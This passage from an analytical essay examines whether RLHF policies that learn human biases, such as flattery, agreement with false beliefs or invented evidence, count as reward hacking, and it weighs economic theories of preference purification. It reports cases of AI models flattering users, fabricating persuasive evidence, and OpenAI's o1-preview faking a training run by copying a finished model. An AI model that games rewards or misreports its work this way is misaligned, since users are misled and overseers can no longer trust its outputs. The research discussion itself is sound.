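Developers can also use raters' explanations and changes of mind as evidence, but the theorem still applies. A rater might explain that she picked the longer answer because it seemed better researched, or change her mind when she sees that it is wrong. Christiano's table already includes everything she would say if asked, and so does the behaviour that Armstrong and Mindermann analyse. Someone who attributes her choice to habit can always add that she gives such reasons out of habit too.

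But nobody has to take that defence seriously. If a developer assumes that learning a relevant fact usually brings people's choices closer to what they want, their corrections become strong evidence of what they want. The shoppers who lowered their ratings after learning that a product was unsuitable almost certainly hadn't wanted such a product. This assumption is still normative, but it is much weaker than assuming that every first choice is right, and few people would dispute it.

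Asking raters to explain a choice is less reliable when no missing fact explains it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of the questions changed what people said about their own values. In another study, some participants changed their view of which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side. People also tend to overlook their own biases. A rater's account of why she liked a warm answer might therefore depend on who asked and how, but that wouldn't show whether she has a settled preference.

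How a person reaches a decision could provide a different kind of evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob is playing so confidently that he might have a better one, and she stays in. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and be relying on his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. Her move is the same either way, but if Alice were a computer program, reading the code would show which calculation she used, assuming the names in the code meant what they appeared to mean. For a human brain, researchers would first have to find out which activity represents what.

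Most people could work out what Alice wants without reading her brain, by watching how she behaves at other times, such as when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people constantly judge one another's wants and mistakes, and that these judgements often agree. Since the theorem applies to people as well as machines, they infer that people must share normative assumptions not learned from observation alone. They hope that a few such assumptions, together with enough data, would make it possible to infer what people want.

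This reply works well for ordinary cases. Hardly anyone would believe that the rater secretly wants short answers, or that the people watching the robot hand liked fake grasps. A system that had learned these shared judgements could rule out such explanations as easily as people do. But people don't always share the same judgements. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people within one culture also disagree about which choices are rational.

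People also find it easier to agree that something is a bias than to say how large it is. Most would accept that someone's social security number shouldn't affect what she pays for chocolate, but they can't tell by intuition how much to subtract from the price. When a rater has missed a false claim, showing her the fact-check avoids the need to calculate a correction. This doesn't work when she knows the facts and still prefers encouragement, and people who agree about everything that happened may still disagree about whether she made a mistake.

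## Does a learned human bias count as reward hacking?

Early examples of reward hacking were clear. A boat in a racing game went round in circles collecting power-ups when its designers plainly wanted it to finish the race. Google DeepMind (2020) calls this specification gaming, which is behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. A student who copies someone else's homework does the same. The flattering answer about the price is harder to classify. It is more like a student learning a wrong answer from the teacher's own faulty answer key. That student hasn't cheated and has learned exactly what the teacher rewards, but still doesn't know the subject.

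### Two positions

Wen and colleagues say a policy hacks its reward when it scores higher on the trained reward without doing better on the target, which in their experiment was correctness. This definition applies however the error got into the trained reward. If people fall for rhetoric, a reward model fitted to their judgements may fall for it too, and a policy that learns to score well through rhetoric has hacked the reward. They regard this as worse than fooling a reward model alone, because people can't reject an error they don't notice. When one earlier system learned to maximise an automatic score for summaries by writing barely readable text, anyone could reject the text on sight.

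Others take the same view. In a 2024 survey on her blog, Lil'Log, the AI researcher Lilian Weng defines reward hacking as exploiting flaws or ambiguities in a reward to score highly without genuinely completing the task. Her examples include answers with biases that mimic the user's preferences. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* puts sycophancy and excessive length at the lowest of four levels of hacking, below fabricated reasoning, manipulation of the judge and tampering with the environment. It describes all four as ways to exploit the gap between the true objective and the trained reward:

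gap = true reward − trained reward

A shared human bias creates such a gap as easily as a flaw in the reward model does. (The size of the gap means little by itself, because the trained reward has no natural zero. What matters is whether the two rewards rank outputs differently.)

Shapira and colleagues instead trace sycophancy to the preferences themselves. They distinguish rewards that check an answer from rewards fitted to preferences. If a program that checks proofs gives higher scores to proofs that agree with the user, its designers specified it wrongly. But developers fit a reward model to preferences so that it will reflect them, so if raters favour agreement, a reward model that favours agreement is working as intended. Shapira and colleagues call sycophancy a failure and never say outright that it isn't hacking, but they mention hacking only as a separate complication that could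 alter their predictions.

*How to get value learning and reference wrong* (Steiner, 2019) helps explain why a good fit isn't enough. Suppose an AI learns a category from examples that people give it. The category that fits best is "the things people would give as examples". If people sometimes mistake realistic plastic strawberries for real ones, that category will include plastic strawberries. The AI has made no learning error, but the people wanted real strawberries. Steiner concluded that such a system is being trained on the wrong task.

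Both sides can accept this description. They disagree about whether the word "hacking" should cover a policy that plays the wrong game well.

### A definition that both sides can use

Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), offered what they call the first formal definition. Write J₁(π) for the average amount of one reward that a policy π earns, and J₂(π) for the average amount of another. The two rewards are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

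J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, switching from π to π′ raises one reward and lowers the other.

Their example is a robot whose owner wants the attic, bedroom and kitchen cleaned and values each room at 1. If the robot earns 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, its reward is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms. If the robot earns 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, its reward is not hackable. It ignores the kitchen, so it sometimes scores a better result the same as a worse one, but it never scores the worse one higher.

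That holds only while the robot always cleans the same rooms. Suppose it can also choose rooms at random. If it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom half the time, it earns 0.5 on average and gives its owner 1.5. Switching to cleaning only the attic raises its own reward to 1 but lowers its owner's to 1, so the rewards are hackable after all. Skalse and colleagues prove that when every random policy is allowed, two rewards are always hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Language models choose their outputs partly at random, so almost any reward model is hackable with respect to almost any target. This means only that a harmful change of policy exists, and training may never produce it.

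In the percentage example, the flattering answer scores 0.85 higher than the blunt one on the trained reward, but 0.5 lower on the target if the target is accuracy. A policy that goes from flattering 30% of the time to 70% gains 0.34 on the trained reward and loses 0.20 on the target, so this pair of rewards is hackable. If the target is instead the human reward, and the reward model predicts raters perfectly, no change of policy can raise one reward and lower the other. The policy and its answers are the same under either target, so people who call the case hacking and people who don't can both apply the definition correctly.

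The definition treats the two rewards alike, so it can't settle which comparison is the right one. Skalse and colleagues admit that this is counter-intuitive. They considered requiring the change of policy to raise the proxy (the imperfect reward used in training), but this gives the same definition. Training an assistant for accuracy would therefore also meet the definition if it lowered users' approval.

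### Proxies that stop tracking the target

Most people would want a definition to say more about when training has gone wrong. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, add two requirements, both based on a starting policy such as the language model before RLHF:

- The trained reward must be a reasonable proxy, which means that it correlates positively with the true reward over the starting policy's behaviour.
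- The optimised policy must earn less true reward than the starting policy did.

In one example, a few self-driving cars share a road with human drivers, and the designer wants shorter journey times. Average speed is a reasonable proxy because faster traffic ordinarily means shorter journeys. But self-driving cars trained to maximise average speed block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flows freely while the cars on the ramps are stuck indefinitely.

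Requiring a reasonable proxy excludes cases where the training reward never tracked the goal. For example, training a policy on the true reward multiplied by −1 makes the true reward fall, but the policy hasn't hacked a proxy. Requiring the true reward to fall below the starting policy's level excludes mediocre results that could have been better.

In the earlier example, the starting policy agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and agreement earns 0.5 more than correction. On these prompts alone, the trained reward has a correlation of −1 with accuracy. By the definition, it therefore isn't a proxy for accuracy, so optimising it can't be reward hacking.

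Suppose instead that such prompts make up a tenth of the total. On the others, the policy is also right 70% of the time, but there the true answers earn 0.5 more. Over all prompts the correlation is 0.77, if the lower-scoring answer counts as zero on each prompt, so the trained reward now qualifies as a proxy. Strong optimisation (β = 4) has these effects:

| Prompts | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
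|---|---|---|
| User states a false belief (10%) | 70% | 24% |
| All others (90%) | 70% | 95% |
| Overall | 70% | 87% |

Overall accuracy has risen, so again there is no hacking by this definition, even though users with false beliefs now get much worse answers. Similarly, in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, an average over all users could hide the harm to the 2% who rewarded harmful behavior.

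Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a guarantee. If r is the correlation and χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, the true reward rises by at least

(1/r) × (rise in trained reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

with both rises measured in standard deviations. In the example above, this guarantees an improvement of 11 percentage points in overall accuracy, and the actual improvement is about 17. The guarantee holds, but it says nothing about any particular group of users.

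Laidlaw and colleagues' RLHF experiment can't show whether inherited biases count as hacking, because they used a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The starting policy earned a true reward of 16.4. Training without a penalty reduced this to 9.2, while training with a penalty based on χ² raised it to 16.9. They did not train a policy directly on the large model, because they found that enough optimisation could hack it too. If the large model can be hacked, the "true" reward must fall short of some further standard, which is not defined in the experiment.

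### Whether the judge becomes less accurate

Wen and colleagues found that people judged the policy's answers less accurately after RLHF than before. That suggests another criterion, that a policy is hacking its reward if training it makes people misjudge its answers more often. This criterion seems to fit cases where the policy invents evidence, and it doesn't require anyone to decide how much encouragement or brevity is worth.

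But raters can also approve a larger share of wrong answers because a policy has improved. Suppose 50 of 100 answers are wrong. Thirty contain easy mistakes that raters always catch, and 20 contain hard ones that they always miss, so raters approve 40% of the wrong answers. If training removes every easy mistake and changes nothing else, raters approve 100% of the remaining wrong answers, although the policy's accuracy has risen from 50% to 80%.

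Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing only questions that both policies got wrong, like the 20 hard ones in the example, which raters missed before and after training. This doesn't fully solve the problem for programs. If a program has an obvious bug and a subtle one, and training removes only the obvious one, the program still fails its tests. Raters are then more likely to approve it, but it is also closer to being correct. Some of the rise in approval of faulty programs could have come from such partial improvements, since the trained policy made fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for.

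The result also depends on how one measures the raters' accuracy. Suppose raters approve every answer that agrees with a false belief, and also approve every correction. If training raises the share of answers that agree from 30% to 76%, the share of wrong verdicts also rises from 30% to 76%. But the raters approve 100% of the false answers both before and after training, so by that measure the policy is no better at fooling them, although it gives more of the answers that do.

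The criterion doesn't apply to a rater's preference for lists, because liking lists isn't a factual mistake.

### Whether the designers would have objected

Another test is whether the designers would have rejected the behaviour if they had foreseen it. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a similar test, by which a model exploits a misspecified reward when it scores highly through a strategy that the developers would have preferred the reward not to favour. One of its examples is a model that becomes sycophantic because its reward model rewards sycophancy more than the developers intended.

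Judging reward hacking by what the designers wanted works well for the robot hand, which they wanted to grasp the object. It also works fairly well for the GPT-4o update, since OpenAI withdrew the model once it saw the flattery. But if a company deliberately trained its assistant to flatter users to keep them subscribed, this criterion wouldn't count the flattery as hacking, because the designers got what they wanted. The assistant would still tell users that their mistakes are correct, just as one that had learned flattery unintentionally would.

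Good behaviour can also count as reward hacking under this criterion. For example, a shop's AI assistant might learn from raters to mention when a rival sells the same product for less. The raters are right to like this, and customers benefit, but the shop would have objected if it had foreseen the behaviour.

Designers may not have a settled view of what they want, either. OpenAI wanted its assistant to be accurate and well liked, but learned how the two goals conflicted only after release. Steiner similarly says that people in general may not have intended any one thing when they gave their examples. The post itself restates its criterion in terms of a "true" reward, but only to the extent that such a reward can be well defined.

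### Five cases

The table applies these criteria to five cases. It takes accurate and informative answers as the target in every column except the one for the human reward. In the first two columns, failing to improve the intended reward is enough to count as hacking.

| Case | Hacking if accurate, informative answers are the target? | Hacking if the human reward is the target? | Hacking for Laidlaw and colleagues? | Judge less accurate? | Designers would object? |
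|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random slip | No | No | No | No | No |
| A shared taste for lists | Yes, if lists add nothing | No | Only if answers get worse overall | Doesn't apply | Usually not |
| Agreement with a false belief | Yes | No | Only if answers get worse overall | Depends on the measure | Usually |
| A reward model's liking for vagueness that people don't share | Yes | Yes | Only if answers get worse overall | Probably not | Yes |
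| Invented evidence | Yes | No, if raters believe it | Not if accuracy stays the same | Yes | Yes |

The table has no column for the definition by Skalse and colleagues because, when the target is accuracy, the answer would be yes in nearly every row. Even random errors can slightly distort the gaps between rewards, and with random policies a slight distortion is enough to meet the definition.

Slips cause little disagreement, because they favour no particular behaviour and training doesn't push a policy to imitate them. A policy that exploits the liking for vagueness is hacking whether it is judged against the target or the human reward, because vague answers are neither what the developer wants nor what raters choose. People can usually tell that an answer is vague, so their judgement needn't get worse.

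The two positions differ on the other three cases, and each leads to an awkward conclusion in at least one. If hacking means departing from the human reward, then inventing evidence isn't hacking, because raters approved more answers after RLHF than before. Few people would accept that. A defender of this view could reply that raters approved the invented evidence only because they had no time to check it, and that only informed choices count. That reply is reasonable, but it replaces the reward raters actually gave with the one they would have given if informed.

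If reward hacking means departing from accuracy, an assistant that overuses lists because people like them is hacking its reward, and so is one that invents quotations. Wen and colleagues take a similar view. They describe a model that learned to write long, lower-quality answers from a reward based on website votes, and they classify this as reward hacking but not as misleading people. Anyone who finds this too harsh can add readability to the target, but then has to decide how much weight to give it.

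The experiment by Wen and colleagues also shows how much the definitions differ. It is clearly hacking by their own definition, because the trained reward rose while correctness barely changed. The definition of Laidlaw and colleagues requires the true reward to fall, so the experiment doesn't count as hacking if correctness is the whole of the true reward. It might count if the true reward also includes the honesty of the arguments.

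Whether a policy hacks its reward depends heavily on the target it is judged against, so it would be clearer to name the target, as in "hacks its reward with respect to accuracy" or "with respect to raters' choices." This wouldn't settle what the target should be, but it would prevent arguments in which each side has a different target in mind.

### Different diagnoses, different repairs

The label matters because different kinds of hacking call for different remedies. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates cases where the reward itself is flawed, which usually require changing what the system is rewarded for, from cases where the environment allows an unintended shortcut, which usually require closing the shortcut. The paper acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy. In the robot hand case, for example, OpenAI changed the environment by adding lines to the scene, but the lines worked by changing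 what raters could see.

Before choosing a repair, a developer also has to check that the training reward caused the behaviour. People often use "reward hacking" for any case in which a model cheats on a task, which *Confusion around the term reward hacking* calls task gaming. For example, researchers asked OpenAI's o1-preview to make a script for training a model run faster. After several failed attempts, it changed the script to copy a finished model and add random noise, so that it looked as if training had taken place. The post argues that models can learn to cheat like this without a faulty reward, and cites an experiment in which this happened with perfectly correct training labels. Better ratings wouldn't have helped there. For the same reason, flattery in a released assistant doesn't by itself show that raters taught it to flatter.

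If the problem is a reward-model artefact, such as high scores for vague answers, raters can help correct it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method that trains a policy on a hand-written reward, asks people to compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy, lowers the reward where it was wrongly high, and repeats. The method was designed for hand-written rewards, but the same idea could expose answers that a reward model overvalues.

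The method uses people's preferences as evidence of the true reward, so it would make the reward less accurate if those preferences were biased. Suppose the original reward correctly ranks the blunt answer about the price above the flattering one. If raters prefer the flattering answer, the repair will lower the blunt answer's high score as if it were a mistake.

Raters who approved of invented evidence presumably didn't want it, so they need to be better informed. More time, the relevant passage, or a critic that points out false quotations could all help. A new reward model would help little if it learned from the same hurried judgments.

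The right way to fix a model's agreement with users' false beliefs depends on why raters favour it. If raters share the user's misconception, a fact-check or independent raters may be enough. If they know the truth and still prefer the agreeable answer, a developer who wants the model to correct users has to train it for something other than raters' approval.

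## Should the target be what people would prefer on reflection?

The simplest target is whatever people actually choose. A developer can observe choices directly, and never has to tell a user she was wrong to like an answer. Many economists similarly judge policies by whether people get what they would choose for themselves. Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, points out that this doesn't require believing that people always know what is good for them. Someone might defer to other people's choices out of respect for their autonomy, or because outsiders seldom know better.

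The rule is harder to apply when choices depend on things that shouldn't matter. In a 1990 experiment, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, and their median valuation of the mug was $3.12. Others received the mug first and said at what prices they would sell it. Their median was $7.12, although both groups could go home with the same mug or the same money. In another experiment, workers choosing a snack for the following week were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) discuss both cases in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They agree that being handed a mug is a poor reason to value it twice as much, but this doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

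Wording can have an even larger effect. *Inferring Welfare from Observed Choices* (Lecouteux and Mitrouchev, 2023) uses a well-known example about a disease that threatens 600 people. When researchers described one health programme as saving 200 people for certain, 72% of respondents preferred it to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When they described the same programme as letting 400 people die, only 22% preferred it.

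Ratings can shift in the same way. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, people who had just checked an answer for errors gave overall scores that followed the errors more closely. "What raters choose" can therefore mean any of several targets, and a developer selects one by designing the rating task, knowingly or not.

Mistakes that come from ignorance are easier to deal with. Some energy companies sell the same product under different tariffs, and customers often fail to find the cheapest. Infante and colleagues accept that these customers are making a mistake, because anyone can rank the tariffs by price. In the experiment by Liang and colleagues, simulated outcomes revealed similar mistakes, where shoppers had bought products that didn't meet their own requirements. There is no comparable way to rank apples against chocolate bars, or encouragement against bluntness.

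### What a better-informed self would want

One way to handle both framing and ignorance is to aim for what a person would want if she knew the relevant facts and thought about them clearly. The philosopher Richard Brandt developed this idea in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He held that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid reflection on the relevant facts, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. If a user liked the flattering answer about the price only because she believed it, she would stop liking it once she had gone over the sum. But her desire for encouragement would pass Brandt's test if she still had it after going over the sum and its consequences many times.

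However, a fully informed person may want things that would be no use to her actual self. Thoma gives the example of someone who would not want to read or learn if she already knew everything in print. We can't infer from this whether she should read now. Similarly, a user who already knew the sum would not need either answer about the price.

Peter Railton's "Moral Realism" (1986) avoids this difficulty by asking what an improved version of a person would want for the person as he actually is. Philosophers call such theories ideal-adviser accounts. Railton's example is a sick traveller who longs for a glass of milk, unaware that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A version of him who knew this would want him to drink clear fluids instead. Similarly, the informed user may not need an answer about percentages, but she can still judge which answer her uninformed self should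 get.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should aim for a related target, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. In a simple case, someone asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box B serves his wish better than giving him box A. Yudkowsky recognised that longer extrapolations are less reliable. The result may be hard to predict, the extrapolated wishes may conflict, and the person as he is now may not see them as his own.

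A standard objection, raised by David Sobel in "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994), is that there may be no single informed viewpoint from which someone can compare all the lives she might lead. Knowing what a life is like may require living it, and some experiences exclude others. For example, someone who remembers other ways of life cannot experience a secluded religious community as a person who has known nothing else does. Living each life in turn may not help, because each could change how she reacts to the next.

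Connie Rosati's "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995) questioned the informed adviser's authority. Someone who had absorbed so much information might have a very different personality, and it isn't obvious why her wishes should have authority over the person she used to be. A user who needs encouragement to keep studying percentages could get poor advice from a version of herself who finds them trivial and can't remember why they were frightening.

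Neither objection has much force against a small correction. Telling a user that 20% of 120 is 24 doesn't make her a different person. The objections are stronger when the information shapes her tastes. She might come to prefer whichever kind of assistant she had used for years, flattering or blunt, so the question of what she would want after experiencing both may not have a single answer.

### Is there a rational agent inside the person?

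Economists have argued in more detail about a closely related idea, preference purification. This means reconstructing what a person would have chosen without errors of reasoning, and treating that as what she really wants. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's *Nudge* takes this approach when it calls a decision bad if the person would not have made it with perfect attention, information, reasoning and self-control.

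Infante and colleagues argue that this treats people as if each had a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell, which distorts the agent's consistent preferences. They find no support for such an agent in psychology. Researchers need to explain consistent choices just as much as inconsistent ones, and can't assume that people's choices would be consistent without errors.

Their main thought experiment is about Joe, who takes cream cake in a cafeteria when the cake is at the front of the counter, and fruit when the fruit is at the front. SuperReasoner is Joe with perfect information, memory, reasoning and self-control. He knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much healthier the fruit would be, but his reasons may not determine which is better overall. If they don't, he makes no error by taking whichever catches his eye, and his choices will depend on the display,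 just like Joe's. Removing Joe's errors therefore might not reveal any hidden preference.

A similar problem affects attempts to calculate purified preferences. In 2001, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker proposed a method for cases such as a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, using the patient's earlier answers to questions about risk. By expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, a chance p of a single prize is worth

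value = p × utility of the prize

Models often fit people's actual choices better when they replace the probability p with a decision weight, w(p). For example, going from a 99% chance to certainty usually matters more to people than going from 10% to 11%. The method estimates w(p) from the patient's answers, then replaces it with p. It makes a similar correction for an excessive dislike of losses.

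The correction treats the difference between w(p) and p as a mistake, but Infante and colleagues ask what the mistake is supposed to be. Someone who has just heard that the chance is 1% will say it is 1% if asked, so she doesn't have a false belief about it. Her choices only look like those of someone who follows expected utility theory with false beliefs. A developer who subtracts the raters' bonus for praise from a reward faces the same question, because the size of the bonus doesn't show that the raters were wrong about anything.

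Infante and colleagues don't object to such calculations if they are described more modestly, as regularisation. An economist mapping unemployment, for example, may have to assign one home address to a person who has two. This makes the data fit the model but doesn't show where the person really lives. A developer could likewise defend a corrected reward as a useful simplification, without claiming to have found what raters truly want.

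### Whether regret reveals a true preference

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who had defended a cautious form of purification, replied to the criticism in *On the Econ within* (2016). He argued that we can identify someone's purified preferences without assuming there is an agent inside them. Suppose Joe cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. These ordinary facts about Joe are good evidence that he would prefer the fruit if he weren't making a mistake.

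The critics' reply, *On the Econ within* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016), adds detail to the story. Joe cares about his health but also values small pleasures and spontaneity. When he sees his waistline in the mirror, he regrets eating the cake. But if he had brought too little money for cake and had to settle for fruit, he might have regretted that instead. Asking Joe which reaction reflects his true self may not help, because his answer could also depend on where he is when he gives it.

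A user's regret can change with circumstances too. She might regret a flattering answer after losing marks in an exam, or a blunt one on the evening she gives up maths. But regret is better evidence when it comes from learning something new. Joe presumably knew about the calories before he looked in the mirror, whereas the shoppers learned that their products were unsuitable only after rating the conversation.

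Even careful reflection can resolve a conflict in more than one way. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, considered two choices:

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| Choice 1 | $500,000 for certain | 10% chance of $2.5 million, 89% chance of $500,000, 1% chance of nothing |
| Choice 2 | 11% chance of $500,000 | 10% chance of $2.5 million |

He preferred the safer option in Choice 1 and the riskier one in Choice 2, a combination that violates expected utility theory. He then imagined a draw from 100 numbered tickets and saw that, in both choices, the options differed on only 11 of them. When he considered just those 11 tickets he preferred the safer option, so he reversed his second preference and felt that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues reply that he had really asked himself a third question and trusted his reaction to it more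 than his reactions to the first two. In their view, he did nothing wrong, but his reversal doesn't show that another person with the same initial preferences would be mistaken to resolve the conflict differently.

### Coherence without an inner reasoner

Beck (2022), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends purification without claiming that anyone's mind contains a hidden source of consistent preferences. He defines a person's purified preferences as those she would have if her beliefs, intentions and preferences were changed as little as possible to make them fit together, regardless of how she formed them.

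Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes this requires choosing the fruit, and believes the choice is up to him. Coherence then requires him to intend to choose the fruit. If he intends to take the cake instead, replacing that one intention makes him coherent. Beck compares purification on this view to tidying a room, and it doesn't depend on finding anything beneath his existing intentions and beliefs.

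However, Joe could also become coherent by giving up his intention to stay healthy, which is also a single change and would leave him free to eat the cake. Beck therefore treats preferences as evidence about a person's welfare, not as what her welfare consists of. Other evidence can then help decide between the two changes, such as the common knowledge that good health usually makes people's lives go better.

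This works, but it relies on more than Joe's preferences. Suppose a user wants to learn percentages and knows she needs correction to do so, but prefers answers that don't correct her. She could resolve the conflict by accepting corrections or by giving up on learning. A developer who chooses for her because they think learning maths is good for people may well be right, but the target then depends partly on the developer's view of what is good for her.

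Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, raises a further problem. She accepts for the sake of argument that people ought to have precise and consistent preferences, but denies that economists can always work out what those preferences would be. Her example is someone choosing a flat by counting advantages:

| Flat | Size | Commute | Distance from nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Close |
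| D | Medium | Short | Far |
| E | Large | Long | Medium |

Flat D beats C on size and commute, E beats D on size and nature, and C beats E on commute and nature, so her preferences are circular. Rationality may require her to give up one of these preferences, but her existing desires may not determine which one. Until she decides, there may be no fact about which flat would be best for her.

A reward model gives each option a single score, so it can't represent such a circle. Suppose people compared these flats in pairs and preferred D to C, E to D and C to E, by 70% to 30% each time. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores would all be equal, so the model would predict a 50-50 split in every comparison, although people had a clear preference in each. Answers that differ in accuracy, warmth and brevity could produce the same result.

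### Four principles that can conflict

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2022), in *Preference Purification in Behavioural Welfare Economics*, present the difficulty as an impossibility result. By a context they mean a feature of the situation that influences a choice but is irrelevant to the person's welfare, such as the position of the cake on the counter. Their later paper states four axioms about how choices relate to welfare:

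- Normative individualism: one option can be better for a person than another only if she would choose it in at least one context. If she would choose it in every context, it is better.
- Choice context-independence: she makes the same choice in every context.
- Normative context-independence: the same option is better for her in every context.
- Consumer sovereignty: in each context, the option she chooses is the better one for her.

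Choice context-independence is a claim about how people behave, and the mug experiment is one of many that contradict it. If people did choose the same way in every context, all four axioms could hold together. Suppose a user compares a flattering answer with an accurate one and prefers whichever appears first on the screen. Consumer sovereignty implies that the better answer for her changes with the order, but normative context-independence implies that it can't. Normative individualism doesn't determine which answer is better, because she chooses each in some context.

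The proof depends heavily on what counts as a context. Screen order clearly does. But if the user prefers encouragement when she is tired, her tiredness might be an irrelevant influence or a good reason to be gentle with her. If it is a good reason, it isn't a context, and the axioms don't conflict. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev acknowledge that the theorist decides which features are relevant, and that the person herself might disagree. They suggest only that a general method for inferring true preferences from inconsistent choices might be impossible, which leaves room for methods that work in particular cases.

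Economists have responded by giving up different axioms. Those who purify preferences reject consumer sovereignty because they think people sometimes choose what is worse for them. Sugden rejects normative context-independence. Instead of ranking the options, he asks whether people have more of them to choose from, however inconsistently they choose. For an assistant, this might mean letting users switch between a blunt and an encouraging style. But as Lecouteux and Mitrouchev point out, his approach offers little guidance on people whose choices depend on something they don't know. A user who can't tell that a quotation is invented doesn't benefit from being able to choose it.

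B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel take a more limited approach. They first discard choices that are clearly mistakes, then count one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available. If the person's remaining choices conflict, they leave the question open. Thoma defends this method in a 2020 paper. She suggests that where choices conflict, a person's underlying desires may be too imprecise to rank the options, in which case there is no hidden ranking for an economist to find. However, the method gives no answer in many cases where a developer has to choose something.

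### When a liking for flattery is an error

We can compare these views using one case. A user asks about the price, prefers the flattering answer, learns that the price ends up 4% lower, and says she still preferred that answer.

| Standard | Is the flattering answer better for her? |
|---|---|
| Her actual choice | Yes |
| Her informed desire | Yes, if she would still want it after full reflection on the facts |
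| An ideal adviser | Only if a fully informed version of her would want her to receive it |
| Coherence among her attitudes | Not if it conflicts with an aim she keeps, such as learning percentages |
| Unambiguous choice | Only if she consistently picks it when she isn't making a clear mistake |
| More options | No verdict, but she should be able to choose |
| Pleasure | Yes, if it makes her feel better overall |

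Bernheim's test, as Thoma explains it, counts a choice as mistaken only if the person misunderstood the options in a way that conflicts with information available to her, and would have chosen differently if she had understood them. The user meets the first condition, because her question contained everything she needed to do the sum. If she would have picked the flattering answer anyway, she doesn't meet the second, so her choice was not a mistake even though her belief about the price was wrong.

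But her saying that she still preferred it is weak evidence that she would have picked it. She may be describing how she felt at the time, defending a choice she has already made, or saying only that she liked the tone. She had to choose between warmth and accuracy, but a third answer could have offered both: "Good question, and lots of people expect that. But the second 20% comes off a bigger number, so you end up at 96." If she prefers this to the flattering answer, she values encouragement, and the false statement was a drawback of the only answer that offered it.

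If she knowingly prefers the false answer even to a warm and accurate one, she cares more about being told she was right than about knowing whether she was. That could be a real preference, but it would be unusual, since most people who ask whether a calculation is correct want to find out.

So her liking for the answer is an error to the extent that it depends on a false belief. Her liking for encouragement is a value if it persists after she learns the facts, stays reasonably stable when irrelevant details change, and fits with her other aims. If it changes with the order of the answers on the screen, she may have no settled preference for a developer to discover.

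Paid raters are a separate case because they choose on someone else's behalf. A developer can respect a rater's autonomy without letting her taste for flattery decide what users hear. If she still prefers the flattering answer after learning that it is wrong, the developer needs to know whether she thinks this user would want it too, and whether she is right. Most of the economic arguments above are about people choosing for themselves, so they support deferring to the user more than to the rater.

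### Better-informed ratings in practice

Developers can't consult a fully informed version of each user, but they can give raters more of the information such a person would have. In the 2025 experiment by Liang and colleagues, an assistant trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome led people to make much better purchases than one trained on immediate ratings. Purchases were judged by whether the product suited the buyer and how much it cost, a standard few people would dispute.

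An AI-written critique can help a judge find errors without waiting for the outcome. In maths experiments that Kenton and colleagues reported in 2026, a trained critic closed about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on the correct answers. But the judge was another AI model, and people may use critiques differently or trust a fluent critic too much.

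General warnings had much less effect in the 2026 study by Ibrahim and colleagues. They slightly lowered people's trust in a flattering assistant but had no clear effect on how people judged their own conflicts. A rater probably needs to know what is wrong with the particular answer she is rating.

Access to evidence isn't enough either if raters lack the time or motivation to use it. In a study by Hosking and colleagues, raters checking authoritative-sounding answers could search the web but still missed most of the false ones. Paying for a careful check of every comparison would be expensive, so a developer might reserve it for answers where a mistake would matter most.

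Experts can catch errors that other raters would miss even with unlimited time, but their authority is limited to their subject. A mathematician can confirm that the price ends at 96, but has no special knowledge of how much encouragement a nervous learner needs, and may underestimate it because she never needed much herself. A developer could therefore ask experts whether each answer is correct, then show users the verdicts and ask which answer they prefer.

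Suppose 70 out of 100 users prefer the flattering answer when they haven't been shown the correct sum. The developer then shows 100 new users the correct sum before they choose. New users are better because people who have already chosen may stick to their choice out of pride. If only 30 of the new users prefer the flattering answer, the reward gap changes from 0.85 in its favour to 0.85 against it, and most of the original preference was probably due to not knowing the correct sum. If 60 prefer it, the gap falls only to 0.41, and training would still favour flattery.

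The gains from outcomes and critiques don't help with that second result, because the experiments measured accuracy and the value of purchases, and these users already know the facts. If a developer accepts their informed choice, the assistant will be trained to give an answer everyone involved knows is false. To reject that choice, the developer needs a standard that doesn't come from these users' preferences.

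## Truth, agreed rules and group choice as alternative targets

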